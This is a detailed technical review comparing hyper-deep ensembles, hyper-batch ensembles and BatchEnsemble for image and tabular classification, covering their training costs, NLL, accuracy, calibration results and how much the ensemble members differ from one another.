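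In general, the procedure trains κ + K² − K networks. A deep ensemble built after the same search requires κ + K − 1 if it reuses the best network found. A fixed-initialisation ensemble requires only the κ networks from the search.

| | 50 trials, K = 3 | 50 trials, K = 5 | 100 trials, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-initialisation ensemble | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 52 | 54 | 103 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 56 | 70 | 112 |

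With five members, the hyper-deep ensemble takes 30% more training than the deep ensemble, but both run up to five networks at prediction time. The gap in training widens for large ensembles because of the squared term. With 100 trials and K = 16, the hyper-deep ensemble trains 340 networks, compared with 115 for the deep ensemble. The gap is also far wider for someone who already knows a good setting, because they can skip the search and train a deep ensemble of five networks instead of the 70 needed for a hyper-deep ensemble.

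### What the experiments varied

Wenzel and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, with different networks and different hyperparameters.

| | Small networks | Residual networks |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and LeNet | ResNet-20 and Wide ResNet 28-10 |
| Data | CIFAR-100 and Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 |
| Varied | One dropout rate and 2, 6 or 8 L2 strengths | One label-smoothing strength and six L2 strengths |
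| Search trials | 50 | 100 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |

The MLP has two hidden layers of 200 units each. LeNet is a small, early convolutional network designed to recognise handwritten digits. Fashion MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. ResNet-20 has 20 layers, while Wide ResNet 28-10 has 28 much wider layers and is by far the strongest of the four networks.

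The small networks have a single dropout layer, just before the output layer, and the search drew its rate from between 0.001 and 0.9. The L2 strengths ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. One version of the search used one strength for all weights and another for all biases. The other used separate strengths for each layer, six in total for the MLP and eight for LeNet. The search scored candidates by their NLL on a held-out fifth of the training images, and everything was repeated with three random seeds.

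These small networks were trained with Adam, so the L2 penalty was not equivalent to weight decay. Their response to the penalty may not carry over to the weight decay that many current training recipes use.

No search varied dropout and label smoothing together, and no experiment varied one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed. The published results therefore don't show whether any improvement in the residual networks comes from the L2 strengths, label smoothing, or both.

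For the residual networks, the supplement states that the deep and hyper-deep ensembles were trained on the full training set, but it also leaves out which images were used to score the candidates. The authors may have run the search on part of the training set and retrained afterwards. If the selection used the test images at all, the reported scores would be too good, and the hyper-deep ensemble would benefit most because building it involves the most choices.

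### Results in small networks

The small networks provide the only direct comparison of a row, a column and a block. The table gives the NLL on test images, averaged over seeds and both versions of the search.

| | Fixed-init., 3 members | Deep, 3 | Hyper-deep, 3 | Fixed-init., 5 members | Deep, 5 | Hyper-deep, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 2.943 | 2.969 | 2.953 | 2.920 | 2.946 | 2.919 |
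| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 2.259 | 2.334 | 2.211 | 2.248 | 2.298 | 2.136 |
| Fashion MNIST, MLP | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.210 |

The fixed-initialisation ensemble, which varies only the hyperparameters, beat the deep ensemble, which varies only the initialisation, in every row of the table at both sizes, even though it needs no training beyond the search. The hyper-deep ensemble also beat the deep ensemble every time. It beat the fixed-initialisation ensemble in six of the eight comparisons, one of them by 0.001, tied in one and lost in one.

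The gains in accuracy were mostly modest. With three members, the hyper-deep ensemble correctly classified 29.1% of CIFAR-100 images with the MLP, compared with 28.9% for the deep ensemble. With LeNet, the figures were 45.2% and 42.1%. On Fashion MNIST, the hyper-deep ensemble was more accurate by 0.6 percentage points with both networks.

Wenzel and colleagues checked these differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test pairs the two methods run by run, ranks the differences by size, and calculates how likely a result at least this lopsided would be if neither method were better. Two datasets, two architectures, two versions of the search and three seeds make 24 pairs. Pairing matters because both ensembles depend on the same initial search, and some searches find better models by chance.

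| Hyper-deep ensemble compared with | Members | p for NLL | p for accuracy | p for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 0.000011 | 0.000021 | 0.25 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.0000091 | 0.000019 | 0.33 |
| Fixed-initialisation ensemble | 3 | 0.073 | 0.0017 | 0.43 |
| Fixed-initialisation ensemble | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0018 | 0.44 |

The usual normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.0000091 when the same method wins all 24 pairs. So the lead over deep ensembles in NLL is real in these experiments. But the 24 pairs cover only four combinations of dataset and architecture, and the tiny p-value does not make the result more likely to hold for a fifth combination.

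### How strong was the deep ensemble?

Part of the hyper-deep ensemble's lead in the small networks seems to come from a weak baseline. The deep ensemble used the best setting found in 50 random trials, which sometimes missed better ones. Wenzel and colleagues also tuned single networks with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. On CIFAR-100 with the MLP, the best single network reached an NLL of 3.082 after random search and 2.977 after Bayesian optimisation. The deep ensemble of three networks reached 2.969, barely better than the single network tuned with Bayesian optimisation. With LeNet on CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble classified 42.1% of images correctly, and the single network from Bayesian optimisation classified 42.0% correctly.

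Every member of a deep ensemble uses the same setting, so a mediocre search result affects them all. An ensemble with several settings depends less on any one of them. The standard errors are consistent with this explanation for LeNet on CIFAR-100, where the deep ensemble's NLL had a standard error of 0.141 and the other two ensembles had about half that, but not for the MLP on the same data, where the deep and hyper-deep ensembles had equal standard errors. The paper does not include a deep ensemble built from the settings that Bayesian optimisation found, so it is unclear how much of the lead over deep ensembles would remain with better tuning.

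The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it repeated the setting that was best for a single network, which is not necessarily the best setting for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt later found such a difference for weight decay on the forest data.

These doubts are familiar in the field. In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) note that retrospective studies of machine-learning papers often find that a simpler baseline works best in practice, because the original comparison used poor protocols or too little tuning. All four hyper-deep authors also co-wrote *Uncertainty Baselines*.

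However, three members chosen by the hyper-deep procedure had a lower NLL than five members of a deep ensemble in three of the four combinations (for example, 2.211 against 2.298 for LeNet on CIFAR-100). The exception was the MLP on CIFAR-100. Someone who has to run the ensemble on millions of inputs may well accept a search that takes more compute if it means running two fewer networks at prediction time.

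### Results in residual networks

The residual networks were a harder test because their deep ensembles perform much better. Wenzel and colleagues reported the following changes in scores from a four-member deep ensemble to a four-member hyper-deep ensemble.

| | NLL | Accuracy | ECE | Normalised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 0.971 → 0.925 | 72.6% → 74.2% | 0.059 → 0.049 | 1.177 → 1.323 |
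| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.661 → 0.652 | 82.6% → 82.8% | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.956 → 1.086 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.193 → 0.192 | 93.7% → 94.0% | 0.010 → 0.012 | 1.393 → 1.451 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.125 → 0.115 | 96.2% → 96.5% | 0.007 → 0.007 | 0.866 → 1.069 |

NLL and accuracy improved in all four rows, but by very different amounts. For Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-100, going from one network to a deep ensemble lowered NLL by 0.150, and varying the hyperparameters lowered it by a further 0.009. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the two reductions were 0.207 and 0.046. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.069 and 0.001 for ResNet-20, and 0.027 and 0.010 for Wide ResNet 28-10.

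The authors describe the gains on CIFAR-10 as consistent but smaller than those on CIFAR-100. That holds for ResNet-20. For four-member ensembles of the wide network, however, NLL fell by about the same absolute amount on both datasets, and by a much larger percentage on CIFAR-10 (8% against 1.4%). The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent across ensemble sizes up to 16. NLL improved for large ensembles, while accuracy was slightly higher at most sizes but not at 3 or 10.

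The wide network's small gain on CIFAR-100 is not very surprising. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that independently initialised networks settle in different minima of the loss and already compute quite different functions. Varying the hyperparameters has to add to this existing diversity.

The normalised measure of disagreement between members was higher for the hyper-deep ensembles than for the deep ensembles in all four rows. Part of the rise comes from dividing by the error rate, which was lower for the hyper-deep ensembles. If that rate is the ensemble's own, two members of the ResNet-20 ensemble on CIFAR-100 chose different classes for about 32% of images in the deep ensemble and 34% in the hyper-deep one. This is a relative increase of 6%, compared with 12% in the normalised measure. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, nearly all of the increase remains after the same correction. Mixed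 label smoothing cannot raise the measure just by making some members less confident than others, because the measure counts only differences in the predicted class.

The small networks showed the same pattern more strongly. With five members, normalised disagreement on Fashion MNIST rose from 0.457 to 0.702 for the MLP and from 0.479 to 0.656 for LeNet. Disagreement hardly changed when a deep ensemble grew from three to five members, but usually rose in a hyper-deep ensemble. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that the hyper-deep ensemble has a more varied pool to draw on.

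The paper does not give the average score of a hyper-deep ensemble's members, so we cannot tell whether they were individually weaker. We also cannot split the improvement in NLL into a change in the members' mean NLL and a change in diversity's contribution. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), which includes hyper-deep ensembles in a study of bias and variance, gives a reason to expect a trade-off. A wider range of models should lower the bias and raise the variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over every model one might have trained, and variance is the spread of individual models around that average.

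If so, varied hyperparameters should help more in larger ensembles, where averaging removes more of the variance. The results for the small networks are consistent with this. From three to five members, the hyper-deep ensemble's lead in NLL grew in all four combinations, for example from 0.123 to 0.162 for LeNet on CIFAR-100. However, the larger ensembles were chosen from 25 candidates instead of 9, which could also explain the larger lead.

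### Did the uncertainty estimates improve?

A lower NLL can come from more correct answers, better-calibrated confidence, or both. Hyper-deep ensembles were more accurate than deep ensembles in nearly every comparison, so their lower NLL alone does not show that their confidence was better calibrated.

The Brier score also improved, as NLL did. For three LeNet members on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.718 to 0.685, and it fell in the other three small-network combinations too. The paper prints these scores as negative numbers, evidently because it leaves out a constant of 1, which is added back here. Both the Brier score and NLL depend on accuracy as well as calibration.

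ECE measures calibration directly, and its results are mixed. The tests found no significant difference from deep ensembles (p = 0.25 and 0.33), and Wenzel and colleagues point out that ECE is noisy. But the averages have a pattern that a single test over both datasets would tend to hide.

| ECE | Deep, 3 members | Hyper-deep, 3 | Deep, 5 members | Hyper-deep, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
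| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Fashion MNIST, MLP | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

The hyper-deep ensemble was better calibrated in every case on CIFAR-100 and worse in every case on Fashion MNIST. Many of these gaps are no larger than the standard errors. The clearest gap is for the MLP with five members on Fashion MNIST, where the scores were 0.009 ± 0.003 and 0.017 ± 0.001.

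One possible reason is that the more the members disagree, the more averaging lowers confidence. For example, if two members each give 0.9 to different classes, their average has no confident answer. This helps if the members are over-confident, but if the deep ensemble is already well calibrated, as on Fashion MNIST, more disagreement can make the average under-confident. This cannot be confirmed from the published scores, since ECE does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence.

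The wide residual network results only partly fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the four-member hyper-deep ensemble had a slightly lower ECE than the deep ensemble (0.019 against 0.022), but large hyper-deep ensembles were slightly less well calibrated than deep ensembles of the same size, even though their accuracy, NLL and Brier scores were better. On CIFAR-10, the large hyper-deep ensembles had the lower ECE.

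The paper gives no scores after temperature scaling, which might have closed some of the gaps in ECE and perhaps in NLL. This omission matters most for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, where both ensembles were noticeably miscalibrated. The paper also does not report how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary test images, which a doctor needs to know when deciding which scans to review. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the mean accuracies of all the ensembles were similar.

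So the statistical evidence supports better probabilities in the broad sense of NLL. For calibration it supports no general claim in either direction.

### Which parts of the procedure matter?

Wenzel and colleagues ran two ablations, meaning experiments that remove or replace one part of a method. Both used the small networks.

The first replaced greedy selection with a simpler rule that takes the K networks with the best individual scores. Greedy selection gave more accurate ensembles of five. This makes sense because the top five networks from a search may have similar settings and make the same mistakes, which the simpler rule does not take into account. The authors report only accuracy for this comparison, not NLL or calibration.

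The second ablation weakens the case for the full procedure more than the first does. It skipped the retraining and used that computation for a longer search, training one network at each of 70 random settings and then running greedy selection once. The table gives the resulting NLL.

| | 70 search models, 3 members | Hyper-deep, 3 | 70 search models, 5 members | Hyper-deep, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
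| CIFAR-100, MLP | 2.957 | 2.953 | 2.924 | 2.919 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 2.214 | 2.211 | 2.182 | 2.136 |
| Fashion MNIST, MLP | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The only notable gap, 0.046 for LeNet on CIFAR-100 with five members, is smaller than the standard error of either score. The authors concede that the differences are not substantial. They write that retraining may be unnecessary if the search is large enough, and that skipping it would also make the method easier to implement.

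The budgets match exactly only for five-member ensembles. By the counting rule above, a three-member hyper-deep ensemble needs 56 models, so at that size the longer search had 14 more models to choose from.

With five LeNet members on CIFAR-100, the fixed-initialisation ensemble selected from 50 models had an NLL of 2.248, the ensemble selected from 70 had 2.182, and the hyper-deep ensemble had 2.136. The 70-model search therefore achieved more than half of the apparent benefit of combining hyperparameters with initialisations, without training any setting twice. The description of that search does not make clear whether its networks shared their starting weights. If they did not, the search also varied both hyperparameters and initialisations, but less systematically.

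The paper reports neither a fixed-initialisation ensemble nor a longer search without retraining for the residual networks. Only the MLP and LeNet results therefore support the claim that varying hyperparameters and varying initialisations complement each other. In the larger residual networks, varying both beat varying initialisations alone.

### "Marginal" gains

NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the paper by Wenzel and colleagues questioned how large these gains were. One of the four wrote that the method only "marginally" improved on earlier ones and that it combined existing techniques. Another found the scores of the three kinds of ensemble "quite close" and asked for the exact range of improvement. This reviewer also wanted results from other architectures, to check that the method didn't work best only for wide residual networks. A different reviewer praised the consistent results but called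 the novelty incremental.

The authors responded with more experiments. The reviewer who had asked about other architectures then raised their score, noting that the new results extended beyond Wide ResNet. The published paper by Wenzel and colleagues includes results for ResNet-20, whose gain on CIFAR-100 is five times that of the wide network, and paired significance tests on the small networks. All four reviewers ended up favouring acceptance, and the meta-reviewer judged that the quality of the experiments made up for the limited novelty.

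The tests indicate that the gains are not just noise, at least in the small networks, but they don't show that the gains are large. ResNet-20 improved considerably on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on CIFAR-10, while the wide network improved little on CIFAR-100 and proportionally more on CIFAR-10. Two architectures and two datasets are too few to predict which of these results a new problem will resemble.

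The meta-review also called releasing the code essential. Nado and colleagues included hyper-deep ensembles in their public collection of methods, for both CIFAR and ImageNet, which made it possible to test them on larger images. Their paper does not establish how well hyper-deep ensembles perform on ImageNet, because its chart of those results shows eight methods without labels to discourage readers from ranking them.

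## Hyper-batch ensembles: learning members and hyperparameters in one training run

A hyper-batch ensemble takes one training run, whereas a four-member hyper-deep ensemble with 100 search trials takes 112. Its members are all part of a single network and share most of its weights, and each member's hyperparameters change while the weights train. Wenzel and colleagues built it by combining the earlier methods BatchEnsemble and self-tuning networks.

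### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let all members share each layer's weight matrix W. Member m adds only two vectors of its own, rₘ with one number per input and sₘ with one number per output. Its weight from input i to output j is

Wₘ[i, j] = W[i, j] · rₘ[i] · sₘ[j]

The factors rₘ[i] · sₘ[j] form a matrix of rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of one another. The computer can therefore apply Wₘ without building it, by multiplying the inputs by rₘ, applying W, and multiplying the outputs by sₘ. If it copies a batch of images once per member and uses that member's vectors on its copy, all members predict in a single pass.

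In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 parameters instead of a million. A four-member BatchEnsemble of a 32-layer network had about 10% more parameters than one network, while a deep ensemble of four has four times as many. BatchEnsemble members are less flexible, though, because each can strengthen, weaken or reverse all the connections from one input or to one output, but can't change one connection separately from the rest.

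| | Single network | BatchEnsemble, 4 members | Deep ensemble, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.3% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 78.3% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.068 |

In these results from Wen and colleagues, BatchEnsemble achieved roughly two thirds to three quarters of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy, but only a sixth of its gain in calibration on CIFAR-100. BatchEnsemble trained for 375 passes through the data, compared with 250 for the single network, because each member saw only a quarter of every batch. Some of its gain may come from this longer training.

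### Self-tuning networks

The best-response function maps each hyperparameter setting λ to the weights that minimise the training loss. Ridge regression has an exact formula for it. With s² = 1 and a least-squares coefficient of 1, the best coefficient is 1/(1 + λ). Deep networks have no such formula, so MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Tuning Networks*, trained the network to approximate the function near the current λ:

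W(λ)[i, j] = W[i, j] + Δ[i, j] · eⱼ(λ)

Here Δ is a second matrix of the same size as W, and eⱼ(λ) is one number per output, which in their version depends linearly on λ. Such an approximation is accurate only over a small range of λ. In the ridge example, the tangent to the exact curve at λ = 1 gives 0.45 at λ = 1.2, where the true coefficient is 0.455, but −1.75 at λ = 10, where the true coefficient is 0.09.

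Training alternates between two kinds of step. In the first, the algorithm draws a random λ close to the current one and updates the weights on training data. In the second, it updates the current λ to lower the loss on validation data. *Delta-STN* (2020), which builds on this work, explains that the random draws let the network learn the best-response curve locally.

On CIFAR-10, with 15 hyperparameters to tune, the self-tuning network reached a test loss of 0.576, compared with 0.651 for Bayesian optimisation. Part of the advantage comes from changing the hyperparameters during training. In a language model, the method began with little dropout and raised the rate to 0.78. The model reached a test perplexity (a word-prediction score; lower is better) of 79.0, compared with 83.2 for the best fixed rate found by a fine grid search. An ordinary network that followed the same schedule scored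 79.9, but one that used 0.78 from the start scored 86.9. Retraining a separate network with a self-tuned member's final hyperparameters could therefore give a much worse model, because those values leave out the schedule the member followed.

### The combined layer

The hyper-batch layer gives each member its own hyperparameters λₘ and its own vectors:

Wₘ[i, j] = W[i, j] · rₘ[i] · sₘ[j] + Δ[i, j] · uₘ[i] · vₘ[j] · eⱼ(λₘ)

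biasₘ[j] = bₘ[j] + δₘ[j] · e′ⱼ(λₘ)

The first term of the weight equation is the same as in BatchEnsemble. The second adjusts the weights according to the member's hyperparameters. All members share its matrix Δ, while uₘ and vₘ make the adjustment different for each member. Each member has its own full set of biases because there are few of them. Wenzel and colleagues replaced the linear e(λ) with a small neural network with 64 hidden units, which did better on validation data.

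In the residual networks they set uₘ = rₘ and vₘ = sₘ to reduce overfitting. The weight equation then becomes

Wₘ[i, j] = (W[i, j] + Δ[i, j] · eⱼ(λₘ)) · rₘ[i] · sₘ[j]

Two members with equal hyperparameters are still as restricted as in BatchEnsemble, but two with different hyperparameters can differ in individual connections. A layer with two members could represent any two weight matrices by setting e to zero for one member and to one for the other. Four members have to share the same two matrices, so their weights cannot all be arbitrary.

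### The training run

Each member has a lower bound a and an upper bound b for every hyperparameter. Values between them follow a log-uniform distribution, in which the range from 0.1 to 1 is as likely as the range from 1 to 10. Wenzel and colleagues first tried the distribution used in self-tuning networks, but it consistently pushed hyperparameters to their lowest allowed values.

1. **Weight step.** For each training example, draw a value of every hyperparameter for every member. Average the members' losses, add the L2 penalties at the drawn strengths, and update all the weights and vectors.
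2. **Tuning step.** On validation data, keep the weights fixed and update the bounds a and b to reduce the validation loss minus τ times the entropy of the distributions.

The small networks trained normally for five passes over the data, then alternated two weight steps with one tuning step. For the residual networks, the hyper-batch ensemble held out 5% of the training images for validation. The other methods trained on all the images, which puts the hyper-batch ensemble at a slight disadvantage.

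The entropy term prevents the ranges from collapsing. If only the validation loss counted, each range would tend to shrink to a single good value, and the network would stop learning how its weights should respond to changes. For one hyperparameter the entropy is

log(log(b/a)) + ½(log a + log b),

which falls without limit as b approaches a. The usual weight was τ = 0.001, so the effect is gentle. Narrowing a range from 1–10 to 1–1.1 pays off only if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.004. The second half of the formula has a side effect, since it rewards larger values as well as wider ranges. Moving a range from 0.1–1 to 1–10 earns a bonus of 0.0023 whatever the data, a slight push towards stronger regularisation.

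Prediction is deterministic because each member uses the mean of its distribution, (b − a)/log(b/a), which is 3.9 for a range from 1 to 10.

The weight step averages the members' individual losses, so it does not reward disagreement. Members differ because they start with different vectors and their ranges can move apart. In one run with the MLP on CIFAR-100, the three members' ranges for one L2 strength settled at different values.

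### Why it cannot vary depth

The tuning step needs the gradient of the validation loss with respect to a and b. L2 regularisation, dropout and label smoothing act during training and normally do not appear in the validation loss, so they can affect it only through the weights. The layer equation makes the weights depend on λ, so a small change in either bound shifts the drawn λ, which changes the weights and then the predictions.

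Depth does not fit this scheme because it cannot vary continuously, and an extra layer needs a matrix that the other members do not have. Width raises a similar problem because members can share matrices only if the matrices have the same shape.

Some discrete settings could also be tuned. MacKay and colleagues tuned the number of holes cut out of training images, a whole number that affects the validation loss only through the weights. The number of units in a layer affects that loss directly, and they note that tuning it would need a different, sampling-based gradient estimate. The learning rate is continuous but does not appear in the training loss, so the layer has no best response to learn for it.

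### Results and cost in residual networks

On CIFAR-100, the hyper-batch ensemble's NLL was about 7% lower than BatchEnsemble's with ResNet-20 and about 2% lower with Wide ResNet 28-10. The two approximate entries in this table come from those percentages.

| NLL | Single network | BatchEnsemble, 4 members | Hyper-batch, 4 | Deep ensemble, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1.178 | about 1.24 | 1.152 | 0.971 |
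| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.235 | 0.193 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | about 0.69 | 0.678 | 0.661 |

With ResNet-20, BatchEnsemble did worse than one well-tuned network, so most of the hyper-batch ensemble's 7% gain only brought it level with that network. On CIFAR-100, the hyper-batch ensemble of ResNet-20s also had a worse ECE than the single network, 0.095 against 0.064.

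The hyper-batch ensemble did much better on the wide network, where it came close to the deep ensemble in NLL and accuracy (82.0% against 82.6%) and matched its ECE of 0.022. But BatchEnsemble alone achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over the single network. Whether the L2 penalty included the rank-one factors mattered more than varying the hyperparameters. When Wenzel and colleagues included them, the best NLL they could find was 0.750, with or without varied hyperparameters.

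The table shows the cost for the wide network on CIFAR-100.

| | BatchEnsemble | Hyper-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36.6 million | 73.2 million |
| Time per pass through the data | 1.10 minutes | 2.16 minutes |
| Passes | 250 | 300 |
| Total training time | 4.6 hours | 10.8 hours |

The second matrix Δ doubles the number of parameters, although four separate networks would need about 146 million. The training times exclude BatchEnsemble's hyperparameter search. Even three trials would take 13.8 hours, longer than one hyper-batch run. The hyper-batch ensemble also needs tuning, since τ, the permitted ranges, the learning rate of the tuning step and the starting values of the vectors must be chosen. The authors searched over these too, and found that the optimiser settings that suited BatchEnsemble also suited their method.

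### Two BatchEnsembles for the same memory

The hyper-batch ensemble has about twice as many parameters as a BatchEnsemble and might do better for that reason alone. With the small networks, Wenzel and colleagues therefore also compared it with two separately trained BatchEnsembles, which together use about as much memory as the hyper-batch ensemble and have twice as many members.

| NLL | BatchEnsemble, 3 members | Hyper-batch, 3 | Two BatchEnsembles of 3 |
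|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 3.015 | 2.979 | 2.980 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 2.350 | 2.283 | 2.188 |
| Fashion MNIST, MLP | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.230 | 0.212 | 0.220 |

The hyper-batch ensemble outperformed a single BatchEnsemble of three in every row. The difference in NLL was significant in a paired test over 24 runs (p = 0.000064), but the differences in accuracy (p = 0.13) and ECE (p = 0.31) were not.

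The hyper-batch ensemble did clearly better than two BatchEnsembles on Fashion MNIST, matched them on CIFAR-100 with an MLP, and did worse on CIFAR-100 with LeNet. In the LeNet case, doubling its training time to equalise the budgets lowered its NLL to 2.255, still well above the two BatchEnsembles' 2.188, and its accuracy was 43.0% against their 46.0%. The paper's statement that BatchEnsemble with twice the parameters still does worse is therefore not true of LeNet on CIFAR-100. The paper does not include this comparison for residual networks.

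The LeNet results on CIFAR-100 also show that more members do not always help. Going from three members to five improved BatchEnsemble from 2.350 to 2.239 but worsened the hyper-batch ensemble from 2.283 to 2.297. Longer training fixed a similar problem in the MLP, but five members remained worse than three with LeNet.

### Are the members different enough?

Members that share most of their weights might all make the same mistake with the same confidence.

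In the wide network on CIFAR-100, the hyper-batch ensemble's members clearly differed in their predictions. Their normalised disagreement was 0.996, slightly above the deep ensemble's 0.956. The members' mean NLL was 0.904 and the ensemble's was 0.678, so diversity lowered NLL by 0.226. Individually, the members were less accurate than the single tuned network, at 78.8% against 80.1%.

With ResNet-20 on the same images, the hyper-batch ensemble's normalised disagreement was only 0.159, compared with 1.177 for the deep ensemble. If the normalisation uses each ensemble's own error rate, two hyper-batch members chose different classes for about 5% of images, and two deep-ensemble members for about 32%. The hyper-batch members were therefore near-copies of each other, although the same layer design produced distinct members in another network.

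Network size is one possible reason. Wen and colleagues expected BatchEnsemble to gain more in networks with far more parameters than the data require, where the weights stay closer to their different starting points. Initialisation is another possible reason. In the wide network, the entries of rₘ and sₘ came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so about 16% of them began negative and reversed a signal, while those in ResNet-20 started with a smaller spread. No experiment separates the two explanations.

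BatchEnsemble is still used as a baseline, for example in the benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*. Two studies from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how well it expresses uncertainty.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members per ensemble and five random seeds. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. The last column shows this measure for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes.

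| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Entropy difference, CIFAR-10 | Entropy difference, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble scored almost the same as a single network, and its members barely disagreed even on images of house numbers. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small MLP on handwritten digits and found that two members almost never chose different classes on ordinary, corrupted or unfamiliar images. The members' weights were also nearly identical. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the rank-one factors make only small changes to the shared weights, and that the gradient common to all members overwhelms these changes during training.

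The reduction in computation was also modest. When every member was trained on all the data, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train and the deep ensemble took 75, though BatchEnsemble had only a quarter as many parameters.

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict with the original results largely to scale, since Wen and colleagues trained wider and deeper networks for several times as long. Wen and colleagues also analysed how differently the members predict, although Zamyatin and colleagues write that they did not. BatchEnsemble members disagreed less than those of a deep ensemble on the full CIFAR-10 training set, but about as much when only half the images were available. The starting values may also have contributed to the conflict. Wen and colleagues found random signs sufficient for diversity, whereas only about 2% of the factors began negative in the 2026 experiments.

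In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested ten-member ensembles of small networks on five tabular datasets and two time series, with five seeds. They concluded that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. On Adult, a census table used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, BatchEnsemble had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score, with 7,584 parameters compared with the deep ensemble's 46,100. To create shifted test data, they moved people or items with extreme values of two influential features from the training set to the test set. BatchEnsemble generally performed as well as the deep ensemble on these data.

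Good scores do not prove that the members were diverse, however. The table gives the same entropy difference for the three classification datasets.

| | BatchEnsemble, ordinary data | Deep ensemble, ordinary data | BatchEnsemble, shifted | Deep ensemble, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Breast cancer | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Phoneme (vowel sounds) | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

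On Adult, where BatchEnsemble had its clearest lead, its members disagreed about a quarter as much as the deep ensemble's. Sharing weights may have helped there by preventing overfitting rather than by representing uncertainty. On the other two datasets, its members disagreed more. For California house prices, the variance between members' predictions was 0.001 for both methods on ordinary data, but on shifted data it rose to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble members can therefore diverge on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably as much as separate networks do.

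Blørstad and colleagues suspect that weight sharing within convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, makes it hard for BatchEnsemble members to differ. They acknowledge that this would not explain why the members of the MLP trained on digits were nearly identical.

Neither study includes hyper-batch ensembles, whose members also train with different penalties and targets and can differ in individual connections through the matrix Δ. The negative result on CIFAR-10 therefore may not apply to them. The encouraging tabular results may not apply either, because those networks were tiny and all their members used the same hyperparameters. The diversity of the wide network on CIFAR-100 shows that a hyper-batch ensemble need not behave like one model, but the ResNet-20 result shows that it can come close to doing so.

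It is also unclear how much of the wide network's diversity comes from the hyperparameters. Comparing the normal hyper-batch ensemble with one that keeps the extra matrix and separate starting vectors, but forces all members to use the same ranges, would isolate their effect. Wenzel and colleagues did not run that control, but they found that hyper-batch ensembles typically had better worst-case results than BatchEnsemble on corrupted images.

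## Tuning and calibrating the ensemble as a whole

The hyper-deep ensemble may outperform the deep-ensemble baseline partly because its settings are better, rather than because they vary. The baseline gives every member the setting that works best for a single network, but a different setting may work better for members of an ensemble. If so, an ensemble whose members all shared that setting would gain part of the same advantage.

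### Why members need less regularisation

Sollich and Krogh (1995), in *Learning with ensembles*, showed that ensemble members can use a weaker L2 penalty than a single model. They studied linear models, where they could calculate the expected error exactly. A stronger penalty adds bias by pulling the weights away from their true values, but lowers variance because the fitted weights depend less on chance variation in training. A single model can lower its variance only by adding bias, but averaging lowers an ensemble's variance without adding any, so its members need less regularisation.

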